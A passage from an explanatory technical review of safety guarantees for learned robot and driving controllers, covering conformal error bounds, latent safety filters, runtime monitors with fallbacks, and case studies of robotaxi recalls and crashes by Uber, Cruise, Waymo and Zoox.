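Here α is the target failure rate, λ the speed of adjustment and T the number of steps. α_traj is the share of each calibration run's errors that may exceed the upper limit. With α, α_traj and λ all at 0.05, the bound over 200 steps is 20%. The proof assumes the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. A slippery area missing from those runs breaks this assumption, because errors there may exceed the upper limit much more often.

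Filters can also be too strict. With at least 99 recorded unsafe actions, conformal calibration can limit the probability that a filter accepts a new unsafe action to 1%, but a filter that refuses nearly everything also meets this limit. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much of this caution the latent code itself causes in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group similar codes and actions into cells. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse 30% of the safe actions to reject every recorded unsafe one.

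One study compared three ways to use safety labels in a visual navigation task: training a classifier on an existing world model, training the world model itself, and training a separate encoder for the filter. The separate encoder separated safe from unsafe actions best. At the same calibrated risk, its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

### Tubes around codes: SLS²

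*Pixels to Proofs* presents SLS², a planner that includes the error margins in the plan itself, whereas a filter leaves the planning to other software. SLS² applies the method described earlier, system level synthesis with conformal error bounds, to the codes of a world model.

A single image doesn't show how fast things are moving, so the state s consists of the current code and its change since the previous image. For a 12-number code, s has 24 numbers. During training, the model predicts five steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next, so it learns to limit accumulated errors. In a task where a two-joint arm had to reach a goal position, this model succeeded in 83.5% of runs. A version trained only on single steps succeeded in 24.5%, and one that received recent codes instead of the current code and its change succeeded in 1%.

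The team calibrated three parts of the planner:

- **Dynamics error.** A conformal ellipsoid again bounds the error of each step, with a plan's permitted failure rate δ divided equally among its T steps.
- **Classifier.** The simulator rendered equal numbers of images that obey and violate the limit, and the team trained a score c(z) that is positive for safe codes. The threshold η comes from violating images that played no part in the training. With 999 of these and a permitted failure rate of 1%, η is the 990th smallest score, or zero if that score is negative.
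- **Familiar region.** Another ellipsoid contains about 90% of the calibration states. Like the trusted region described earlier, it must contain the whole tube.

For every step k, the planned code must then satisfy

c(planned code) ≥ η + τ_k

where τ_k is the largest amount by which the errors inside the tube could lower the score, according to a linear approximation.

The theorem says that the real codes and actions stay inside the tube for all T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof adds up the failure rates of the steps and requires three assumptions:

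- Each error during operation is exchangeable with the calibration errors.
- The ellipsoid used in the plan also covers the possible errors at the state the robot actually reaches.
- The corrections work for every error in the ellipsoids, with the model's linear approximation standing in for the model.

Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to justify. The calibration errors come from recorded movements, mostly by expert controllers, while the planner chooses its own actions. The team varied the starts and goals in the recordings to make them representative, and the familiar region keeps the planner near the recorded states. But that region doesn't restrict the actions, and staying inside it doesn't make the errors exchangeable. The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but the appendix says the data come from the same expert recordings as the training data. If the model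 had trained on those exact transitions, its errors on them would be too small.

The theorem also covers only the dynamics error. The classifier's threshold has a separate failure rate, which applies to images from the same distribution as the calibration images, not to codes the planner selects. The method does not bound the encoder error.

### Results with and without tubes

The team tested SLS² in simulation on 35 random start-goal pairs for each of three tasks. The two-joint arm had to keep its second joint outside a certain range of angles. In the cube task, an arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. In the rope task, two arms had to carry a rope over a bump. The table shows the share of runs without a violation.

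| Planner | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Constraint without tubes, inside the familiar region | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Constraint without tubes, region ignored | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| Latent reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The planners without tubes used the same world model and calibrated classifier threshold as SLS² and lacked only the margin τ_k for dynamics error (and, in one version, the familiar region). In the cube task, the arm tends to lift the cube higher than necessary, so the optimal plan that satisfies the constraint is likely to run along the limit, where any upward error is a violation. If upward and downward errors are equally probable and independent, a plan that follows the limit for ten steps has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of exceeding it. With a margin of three standard deviations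 and normally distributed errors, the probability falls to about 1.3%. Constraints without tubes worked for the two-joint arm, presumably because its path didn't have to follow the edge of the forbidden range.

The reachability filter has no such margin either, and it intervenes only when its value function indicates danger. In the rope task, the team found that this function failed to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, and the filter did worse than no constraint. The team had built its own version of the filter, so Nakamura and colleagues' software may perform differently.

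The 100% results don't confirm a strong guarantee, because the true failure rate could still be about 8% after 35 runs without a violation. For the rope, the team calibrated the dynamics error with a failure rate of 0.4 over a ten-step plan, or 4% per step, so the guarantee for one plan is only 60%. With replanning after every step, the guarantee falls to zero after 25 steps, while the recorded rope movements lasted about 80 steps on average. SLS² reached the goal safely in only 89% of the rope runs.

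Each planning step took 0.36 s for the cube and 0.65 s for the rope, compared with 0.05 s between steps in the recordings. Computing the margins took less than a tenth of the planning time. The team also moved a rope with two real arms, but used a version of the planner without constraints or tubes.

### Driving with learned safety scores

Street scenes are far more varied than a tabletop, and most camera-based driving planners don't calculate tubes. Many generate a set of paths and use a neural network to score them. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, present such a planner, called DrivoR, from the research laboratory of the car-parts supplier Valeo. It works in three steps, which *RiSE-Drive* (2026), a later system built on it, sets out formally:

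1. An encoder compresses the images from several cameras into a small set of codes.
2. One network uses the codes to propose several paths, each a sequence of future positions of the car.
3. Another network predicts separate scores for each path, for aspects such as safety, comfort and efficiency, and the car takes the path with the best overall score.

The scoring network learns to imitate an *oracle*, a program that rates paths using information the car lacks while driving. Engineers can change the driving style by weighting the separate scores differently. However, the safety score is a prediction, so choosing the best of many paths favours those whose safety the network overestimates, as with the robot that compared 1,000 plans beside a wall. DrivoR has no error bound to correct for this.

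*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a world model can plan a drive without a trained policy or scorer. The model receives two seconds of images from the front camera and predicts image codes for the next four seconds along each of 256 prepared paths. The planner picks the path whose final code is closest to that of a goal image. Compressing the codes reduced planning time to 0.8 seconds per scene, compared with more than 90 seconds for two earlier models.

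The goal image in these tests was the real camera image from four seconds later in the recording. A car on the road doesn't have this image, so the tests evaluate the world model rather than a complete driving system. Over 12,146 scenes, the chosen path ended an average of 4.0 m from the human driver's position, mostly too far ahead or behind. With 8,192 paths to choose from, the distance fell to 2.8 m, but planning took 18 seconds.

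The NAVSIM benchmark combines several measures of driving quality into a score out of 100 and multiplies it by safety terms, such as those for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A serious violation can therefore reduce a scene's score to zero.

| | 256 paths | 8,192 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety terms | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| With the safety terms | 67.3 | 72.9 |

The drop with 256 paths is as large as if one scene in five had scored zero. This is unsurprising because the planner only compares codes with the goal and never checks whether a path is safe, so a path can end near the right place and still cut across a pavement. When Zhu and colleagues instead used the encoder in a policy trained to imitate human drivers, the policy scored 85.4 with the safety terms.

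Even a score of 100 would not guarantee safety, because it is an average over recorded scenes and does not limit the risk in the next one. The 12,146 scenes, at four seconds each, cover about 13.5 hours of driving. If a planner had no collisions in them, and the scenes were independent, its true rate could still be one collision every 4.5 hours in similar scenes. The theorem for SLS² does limit the probability of leaving the tube, but only if its assumptions hold.

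A good score may also not carry over to another benchmark. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), earlier driving models with fully public code and data, including DrivoR, either use only one benchmark or need a separately tuned version for each. The article also reports that driving policies often learn to simply keep the car's current speed, which works well in training because current speed is a good prediction of future speed in most recordings. Such a policy brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. To counter this, KE:SAI first trains the network to interpret images and only later adds the car's speed as an input.

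## Checking the model during operation and falling back

Engineers estimate most error bounds before a machine starts work, so the bounds may no longer hold when conditions change. A *runtime monitor* is software that checks during operation whether the machine's observed behaviour still fits its model. If it doesn't, the machine switches to a prepared *fallback action*, such as a controlled stop.

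A safety proof applies to a real machine only while the machine behaves like the model in the proof. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex turns this condition into checks that a computer can run at every step.

### ModelPlex on the water tank

In the water-tank example, a controller sets the inflow f at least every ε seconds. The tank can't overflow if f never exceeds (m − x)/ε, where m is the tank's capacity and x is the amount it currently holds. If a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and ε is 2 s, the rule allows an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second.

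The simplest monitor would raise an alarm when the level exceeds 10 litres, but by then the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex works as follows:

1. Before operation, engineers prove that the rule is safe for the model x′ = f.
2. A *controller monitor* checks each inflow the controller chooses before the command reaches the valve. It rejects 0.8 litres per second and passes 0.4.
3. A *prediction monitor* checks whether the chosen inflow would still be safe if the real tank deviated from the model within a stated bound. If the real inflow can exceed the command by 0.2 litres per second, a command of 0.4 could raise the level to 10.2 litres, so the monitor rejects it. The highest command it passes is 0.3.
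4. Two seconds later, a *model monitor* compares the new level with the prediction. A command of 0.3 should result in 9.6 litres. If the sensor shows 9.9, the model doesn't explain what happened.
5. If any check fails, a fallback action that engineers have proved safe, such as draining the tank, replaces the controller's choice.

The tank is still safe at 9.9 litres because the prediction monitor allowed for the deviation. In practice, sensor readings never match predictions exactly, so engineers build tolerances for measurement error, disturbances and clock drift into the model to keep the machine from falling back constantly.

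Mitsch and Platzer prove that if every pair of successive measurements passes the model monitor, every measured state is safe. Each passing pair is a step the model allows, so the model's safety proof covers the whole run. A theorem prover derives the monitors from the model and proves them correct. The controller monitors it derived automatically ranged from 12 arithmetic and logical operations for a water tank to 163 for a car that obeys variable speed limits, so a computer can evaluate them quickly. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page, describes software that translates such monitors into machine code with a proof of correctness and that was tested on a small ground robot.

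The controller can be an unverified neural network, because the controller monitor checks only its output. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes this setup for cars.

The guarantee requires a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. If the valve sticks fully open and lets in 1 litre per second, the tank overflows after one second, and the model monitor detects the problem only a second later. Mitsch and Platzer write that if deviations have no limit, no controller can guarantee safety between measurements. The fallback can then only reduce the damage.

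They also simulated a tank whose controller made a decision every two seconds. At 4 s, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe inflow. Between 12 and 14 s, an unexpected extra inflow added 10% of the tank's capacity. The model monitor detected it at 14 s, whereas a monitor that checked only the controller's commands would have missed it. The fallback kept the tank from overflowing because the disturbance was small.

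### Keeping several candidate models

A car can't continue its trip every time the road differs from its one model. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the machine several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At every step, the software does the following:

1. Drop every candidate that the latest observation contradicts.
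2. Find the actions that are safe under *all* remaining candidates.
3. Carry out one of these actions and observe the result.

Their theorem guarantees that the machine stays safe if one of the candidates is accurate and the remaining candidates always have at least one safe action in common. Observations never contradict the accurate candidate, so it stays in the set, and every action the software allows is safe under it. The second condition can fail if, for example, one candidate requires swerving left and another right.

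Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 25 m behind a stationary lorry. Its software has a dry-road model, in which the car can brake at 8 m/s², and a wet-road model, in which it can brake at 4.5 m/s². Coasting for half a second is safe under the dry-road model but not under the wet-road one, so the software rules out coasting and the car brakes fully.

After 0.3 s, the dry-road model predicts a speed of 12.6 m/s and the wet-road model 13.7 m/s, a difference that an ordinary speed sensor can detect. If the road is dry, the car discards the wet-road model. It has 20.9 m left and needs only 9.9 m to stop, so it can release the brakes and wait to see whether the lorry moves off. If the road is wet, the car keeps braking and stops just at the lorry.

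Gentle braking wouldn't show which model is accurate, because both surfaces can provide a deceleration of 3 m/s² and so both models predict the same result. Fulton and Platzer also describe an active version of the method that favours actions for which the candidate models predict different results. They prove that if every state offers a safe action that distinguishes a wrong candidate from the accurate one, the probability that the method has eliminated the wrong candidate approaches 1 over time. For the car, that action is brief, hard and uncomfortable braking.

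If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car at only 2 m/s², neither candidate model is accurate. The car brakes at once, as the wet-road model requires, and still hits the lorry at 11 m/s. The observations contradict both models, which leaves the set empty. For this situation, *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) suggests using an unverified model as a last resort, without a guarantee. Engineers could add an ice model to the set, but the car would then have to start braking 56 m before every stationary obstacle unless it had already tested the road.

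In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to its commands. The method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that used a single model had 204. The candidate models included the true one, so the experiment didn't test what happens when none of the candidates is correct.

### When conditions change again

This method permanently discards a candidate model once observations contradict it. If a car rules out the wet-road model on a dry street and reaches a wet street a minute later, the theorem no longer applies because the remaining model is wrong.

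AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, judge candidates only by their recent predictions. For each candidate j, their safety filter adds up the squared prediction errors of the last W steps to get a score E_j. It keeps every candidate with

E_j ≤ E_min + η

where E_min is the lowest score and η a tolerance. The filter then requires the barrier condition to hold under every candidate it has kept. With η = 0, it relies on the best-fitting model alone, and with a large η it guards against all of them.

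While the car coasts, the dry-road and wet-road models make the same predictions and get the same score, so the filter keeps both. Hard braking on a dry road eliminates the wet-road model. With a one-second window, the filter restores the wet-road model one second after the car releases the brakes, when the window no longer contains any braking. In that second, the car travels up to 15 m relying on evidence from the previous stretch of road. A shorter window reduces this distance but makes the scores more sensitive to noise.

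The safety theorem requires less than an exact model. The barrier condition must be at least as strict under one candidate as it is in reality, the filter must keep that candidate, and some action must satisfy all the conditions. For limits that respond to an action only after several steps, a change of conditions alone must also not break an intermediate condition. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a large enough η exists, but the filter can't calculate the smallest safe value, so they chose η by experiment.

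In simulation, a drone carrying an unknown load through sudden wind reversals stayed safe and reached its goal from every random starting point. The other adaptive and robust methods had success rates from 0% to 88%. The team also tested the filter on a small race car with varying tyre grip.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Many such fallbacks follow the *Simplex architecture*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. They have to design a separate switching rule for each system.

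The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent a failure. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a small proven region for the safe controller limits what the faster controller may do. If a car travelling at 15 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² but the proof for its safe controller covers only 4 m/s², the monitor has to switch 28.1 m before an obstacle instead of 14.1 m. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region by choosing among several safe controllers according to the situation.

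Switching between controllers doesn't by itself detect a wrong model. Mitsch and Platzer note that earlier switching methods assumed the machine matched its model perfectly, whereas their model monitor also checks the physical result.

### Detecting unfamiliar behaviour

A monitor can also check whether a learned forecast is probably unreliable. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, built one for a car approaching a pedestrian. Ten small networks predict the pedestrian's next position, and the monitor measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement stays below a threshold, the planner avoids the average predicted path. Otherwise, it avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 m/s.

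Conformal prediction sets the threshold at the 97th smallest of 100 calibration values, which should produce false alarms in about 4% of checks. As with UNISafe, this calibration doesn't limit how often the monitor misses unfamiliar behaviour.

In ten of the simulated runs, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 s and then ran at the car to force a collision.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| False alarms with normal pedestrians | 12 of 270 checks (4.4%) |
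| Detections after the pedestrian started running | 210 of 230 checks (91.3%) |
| Collisions with the complete method | none |
| Car got past a normal pedestrian, complete method | 60% of runs |
| Same, always trusting the forecast | 70% of runs |
| Same, always avoiding the reachable set | never |

The 20 missed detections were the first two checks after the change in each of the ten runs, so the 8.7% miss rate reflects a consistent delay rather than random misses. The monitor ran about every 0.2 s, so it took roughly half a second to react, and the car covers about 5 m in that time at its initial speed of 10 m/s. The pedestrian started about 40 m ahead, which left enough room, and never ran faster than the 4.5 m/s that the fallback assumed. Ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 26%.

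*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) applies a similar calibration to perception errors and proves a guarantee for the monitor and the fallback together. The guarantee holds at a chosen risk level only if engineers collect the calibration runs with the same planner and fallback that will be used in operation, and the environment's distribution stays the same afterwards. It therefore doesn't cover kinds of faults that were absent from those runs.

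### Alarms that come too late

A model monitor wouldn't save the car behind the lorry if the car had only the dry-road model. Coasting doesn't test the brakes, so the monitor can't detect the error until the car brakes, when it is already too close to stop. The monitor then raises the alarm because the car slows by 0.45 m/s in the first tenth of a second instead of the predicted 0.8 m/s. But the fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing.

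*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that monitors classify each assumption as established, violated or unknown, because failing to detect a violation doesn't prove that the assumption holds. While the car coasts, its grip is unknown. A planner that treated unknown grip as low would brake 25 m before the lorry.

The alarm can come earlier if the car has another sign that the road is wet, such as a camera image. The gap then has to cover the distance travelled at full speed before the brakes engage, plus the braking distance on the wet road. This total is vτ + v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed, τ is the delay before the brakes engage, and a is the deceleration on the wet road.

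| Delay between the first sign and full braking | Gap needed at 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 25 m |
| 0.2 s | 28 m |
| 0.5 s | 32.5 m |
| 1 s | 40 m |

The delay includes sensing, computing and the response of the brakes, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says a monitor must allow for all three. Some proofs leave out part of the delay. For example, the theorem in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) assumes that the machine switches to its fallback instantly. At 15 m/s, every tenth of a second that a proof leaves out adds 1.5 m to the gap.

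Measuring tyre grip directly can take time. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) describes a system that deliberately varies the torque at the wheels to learn how much force the tyres can transmit. The uncertainty in its estimate fell slowly during the first second and sharply after that. *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control* (2021) combines accurate estimates of grip at the car's present position with less accurate ones for the road ahead. In simulation, the combined estimate didn't exceed the real grip even with worst-case errors.

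In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) measured how often alarms come in time. They simulated a small car with an MPC planner in crossing traffic. The planner's model left out tyre slip, steering delay and the limits of the motor. In 309 of 2,000 scenarios, the car crashed even though braking could at first have prevented it. For each of these crashes, they calculated the last moment when braking alone would still have worked and counted an alarm as timely if it came at least 0.1 s before then.

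A set of 15 detectors based on distance, speed and time to collision gave a timely warning in 146 of the 309 cases, while the team's own monitor did so in 213. The monitor uses a by-product of the planner's calculation that shows how much each safety limit worsens the planner's objective, so it responds to how hard an obstacle is to avoid as well as how close it is. In 85 cases, only this monitor gave a timely warning. When the team repeated those runs, full braking from the alarm onwards prevented 82 of the crashes.

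In the remaining 78 cases, neither system warned in time. Each of these crashes set off an alarm, but typically 0.05 s after the deadline. When every measurement arrived 0.1 s late, the number of crashes that braking could have prevented rose from 309 to 969, whereas reducing the tyres' friction by a quarter raised it only to 402.

### The cost of false alarms

A lower threshold produces earlier alarms but also more false ones. At 4.4% per check and about five checks per second, the pedestrian monitor would raise a false alarm roughly every five seconds. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every two minutes if the errors were independent. The actual reduction would be smaller because successive checks of the same pedestrian tend to agree. Requiring the second alarm would also delay every real alarm by another 0.2 s.

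Contreras and colleagues also tested their detector with a larger forecasting model and recordings of street traffic. They counted a whole path as unfamiliar if any step exceeded the threshold. The detector wrongly flagged 13.9% of 6,230 normal pedestrian paths and missed 8.3% of 230 altered ones. At that rate of false alarms, a car would fall back for about 14 of every 100 normal pedestrians it passes.

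The false-alarm rate can also change between calibration and use. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robot arms that use a learned model to follow spoken or written instructions. One type of monitor, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, averaged 26.5% in the tests. It ranked runs well by how likely they were to fail, but in one set of tests its alarms were timed no better than random ones.

### When the fallback is unsafe

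The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback, and stopping can be dangerous. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway, 30 m apart. A monitor in the front car raises a false alarm, and the car brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The rear car hits the front one about 3.5 s after the alarm, with a speed difference of 13 m/s. If the front car had slowed at 3 m/s² instead, the driver behind could have stopped in time. But the front car would have needed 150 m to stop, so if the alarm had been real and a lorry had been standing 80 m ahead, the car would have hit it.

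Some machines can't safely stop where they are, so their fallback is also a plan that depends on predictions. A drone has to land, and a walking robot may fall if it freezes in mid-step. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a mug. The arm can put the mug down only if there is a suitable surface and a clear path to it. Before it continues, it has to check whether the area is clear and the load is stable.

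The predictions used to plan a fallback can share the fault that triggered the alarm. If the monitor detects weak brakes and the car responds with an emergency stop calculated for strong ones, the car will travel too far before stopping. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* states the general rule that a fallback's guarantee can't rely without qualification on the assumption whose failure triggered the fallback. The car's emergency stop therefore has to be safe with the weakest brakes that engineers consider possible.

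A shared fault can also prevent the alarm. If the perception software misses the lorry, the planner, the monitor and the fallback all treat the road as empty. Running three copies of the same software doesn't help, because all three can miss it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such shared design faults are common in learned components and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces them. A separate radar might detect the lorry that the camera software missed and trigger the brakes, but on a wet road at 15 m/s it would have to trigger them while the lorry was still at least 25 m away.

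## Robotaxi safeguards, recalls and crashes

Driverless taxis combine many of the parts described so far, including learned forecasts, a separate check on the planned path, and a fallback. Their operators publish only outlines of how these parts work, but recall filings and crash investigations give more detail about what happens when a prediction is wrong.

### What operators disclose and what outsiders can check

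Waymo's software uses cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and detailed maps made in advance. A separate layer, which Waymo calls a "hard backstop", checks every planned path. Another program, the Critic, looks for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving in the millions of miles the fleet drives each week.

Mobileye has published the RSS formulas, so anyone can check the mathematics. The formulas don't reveal which braking values a particular car uses.

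Recall filings describe some safeguards. Manufacturers write the filings, and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) states that Zoox's robotaxis have a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. The report concerns a crash in San Francisco in May 2025, when an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. At very low speed, its software could lose track of a person lying next to it. Zoox updated the software on 270 vehicles. A planner that treated the space beside the vehicle as occupied until the sensors showed it was empty would probably have kept the robotaxi still, though this is an inference.

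Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a fallback that could move the car to the roadside after a crash. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software because the car could move when it shouldn't. NHTSA (2023) warned that this movement could injure someone or cause another crash.

Outsiders can learn from such filings when an event happened, how many vehicles had the affected software and when the company changed it. The operators own the cars, so a recall usually means they install an update themselves. The filings contain less information about causes. The cause field is blank or marked "NR" (not reported) in Waymo's 2024 filing on a towed pickup and its May and June 2026 filings on a flooded road and freeway construction zones. None of the three mentions the path-checking layer, so outsiders can't tell whether it approved the paths that led to the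 recalls.

| Case | Vehicles recalled | Outcome | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | no recall | pedestrian killed | perception and forecast |
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | 300 | bus hit from behind | forecast |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | 444 | pickup hit twice | forecast |
| Zoox, car leaving a driveway, 2025 | 270 | collision, no injuries | forecast |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | 3,791 | empty car swept away | unmodelled condition or ranking of risks |
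| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | 3,871, later 4,488 | no collisions reported in the later events | perception, ranking of risks, or both |

### Wrong forecasts of other vehicles

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car's software detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software assumed the hidden front section was still moving forward and the rear section would follow it. The bus was actually slowing down. The car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to The Robot Report. Two days later, Cruise installed new software on all its vehicles.

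The rear section was still visible, so the car could probably have detected the error. If the bus braked at 2 m/s² while the software predicted a constant speed, the rear section would have been 1 m short of its predicted position after one second and 4 m short after two. A monitor that compared predicted and measured positions could have triggered the brakes earlier. The RSS following distance doesn't depend on this kind of prediction. Cruise's report doesn't discuss either check, so their benefit here is an inference.

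Waymo's software misjudged a different pair of connected vehicles. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a center turn lane, with the pickup angled into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries. Waymo updated its cars between 20 December and 12 January, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

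The filing doesn't give the predicted path, but it describes the pickup as "persistently not tracking behind" the truck, which suggests that the software expected the pickup to swing in behind the truck. If so, the forecast was wrong in every planning cycle, and an adaptive conformal region would presumably have grown with each miss. A warning from the first car to the rest of the fleet might also have prevented the second collision.

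On 8 April 2025, a car in Las Vegas was edging out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed down and steered to the right (Claims Journal, 2025). But the driver stopped to let the robotaxi pass, as drivers often do, and the two vehicles collided.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls the error an "inaccurately confident prediction". Zoox paused all driverless operations. It resumed service two days later in areas with lower maximum speeds, after simulations showed that the problem occurred only above 40 mph (64 km/h). By 17 April, all its vehicles on public roads had new software, but the filing doesn't describe what changed.

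Contingency planning addresses this kind of error. A planner that considered both possibilities would have had to choose a first action that was safe whether the other car stopped or pulled out, such as braking earlier without swerving. This is again an inference, and it assumes that the software gave enough weight to the possibility of the car pulling out to plan for it. The filing doesn't explain the 40 mph threshold, but stopping distance may be part of the reason. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 23 m to stop from 40 mph and 13 m from 30 mph.

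### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's predictions from Uber's data.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none, not in the SUV's path |
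| 5.2 s | unknown object | stays where it is |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8–2.7 s | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | unknown object | stays where it is, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Perception and forecasting therefore both failed, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed to the crash.

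The software detected the emergency 1.2 s before impact but, as designed, delayed braking for one second to check whether the alarm was real. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software calculated that even its maximum braking of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent the crash. In that situation, it was designed only to slow down gradually and sound an alert.

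In practice, the fallback was the human operator. According to the NTSB, she had been looking down for about five seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the SUV, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands.

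By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had made several changes:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes.
- It no longer delays braking in an emergency, and it brakes even if it can only reduce the impact.
- Braking force can build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's emergency braking stays on.

Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a newer version of the software and reported that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB's account includes this result, but Uber ran the simulation itself.

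A rough calculation suggests that the SUV would have slowed down in time if its planner had avoided anywhere an unknown object could reach at walking speed, even without classifying the woman correctly. Under the old limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, the SUV needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.3 s before impact. The radar had detected the woman 3.3 s before that point. Judging by the lane widths, she was about 7 m from the SUV's lane when detected, a distance someone walking at 1.8 m/s can cover in four seconds. A planner this cautious would also have slowed down for many people and objects that never entered the road.

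Even a late reaction would have reduced the harm. If the SUV had started braking 1.2 s before impact under the new rules, still at no more than 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 10 m/s (37 km/h) instead of 17 m/s. These estimates are inferences from the NTSB's data and don't appear in its findings.

### Driving into detected floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but injured nobody.

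That same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict its service when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA (2026) required an amended report describing one.

Perception worked well enough to detect the danger. The software may have lacked an adequate model of what deep water does to a car, or it may have ranked stopping on a fast road as the greater risk. According to the filing, the problem occurs on "higher speed roadways", where other drivers are more likely to run into a stopped car. This fits the second explanation, but the filing doesn't settle the question.

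A monitor that compares the car's motion with its model would probably have reacted too late, since the motion may look normal until the water is already deep. A hard constraint could have worked better, such as a rule that the car may enter water only after establishing that it is shallow enough. At 40 mph, braking at 4.5 m/s² on a wet road, the car would have had to start braking about 36 m before the water. Such a rule would also stop cars at harmless puddles whose depth they couldn't measure. This assessment is an inference.

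Zoox had a similar problem with smoke. In July 2026, the company recalled all its autonomous vehicles after one apparently drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, according to Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in at least two ways in spring 2026. In Phoenix, cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area events to software that wrongly prioritized other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. That wording does not establish how many of these errors came from perception and how many from the ranking of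 risks.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events. In June, it installed software that recognizes construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it might be in one. It also improved its procedures for planned closures and expanded the help that remote staff can give. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

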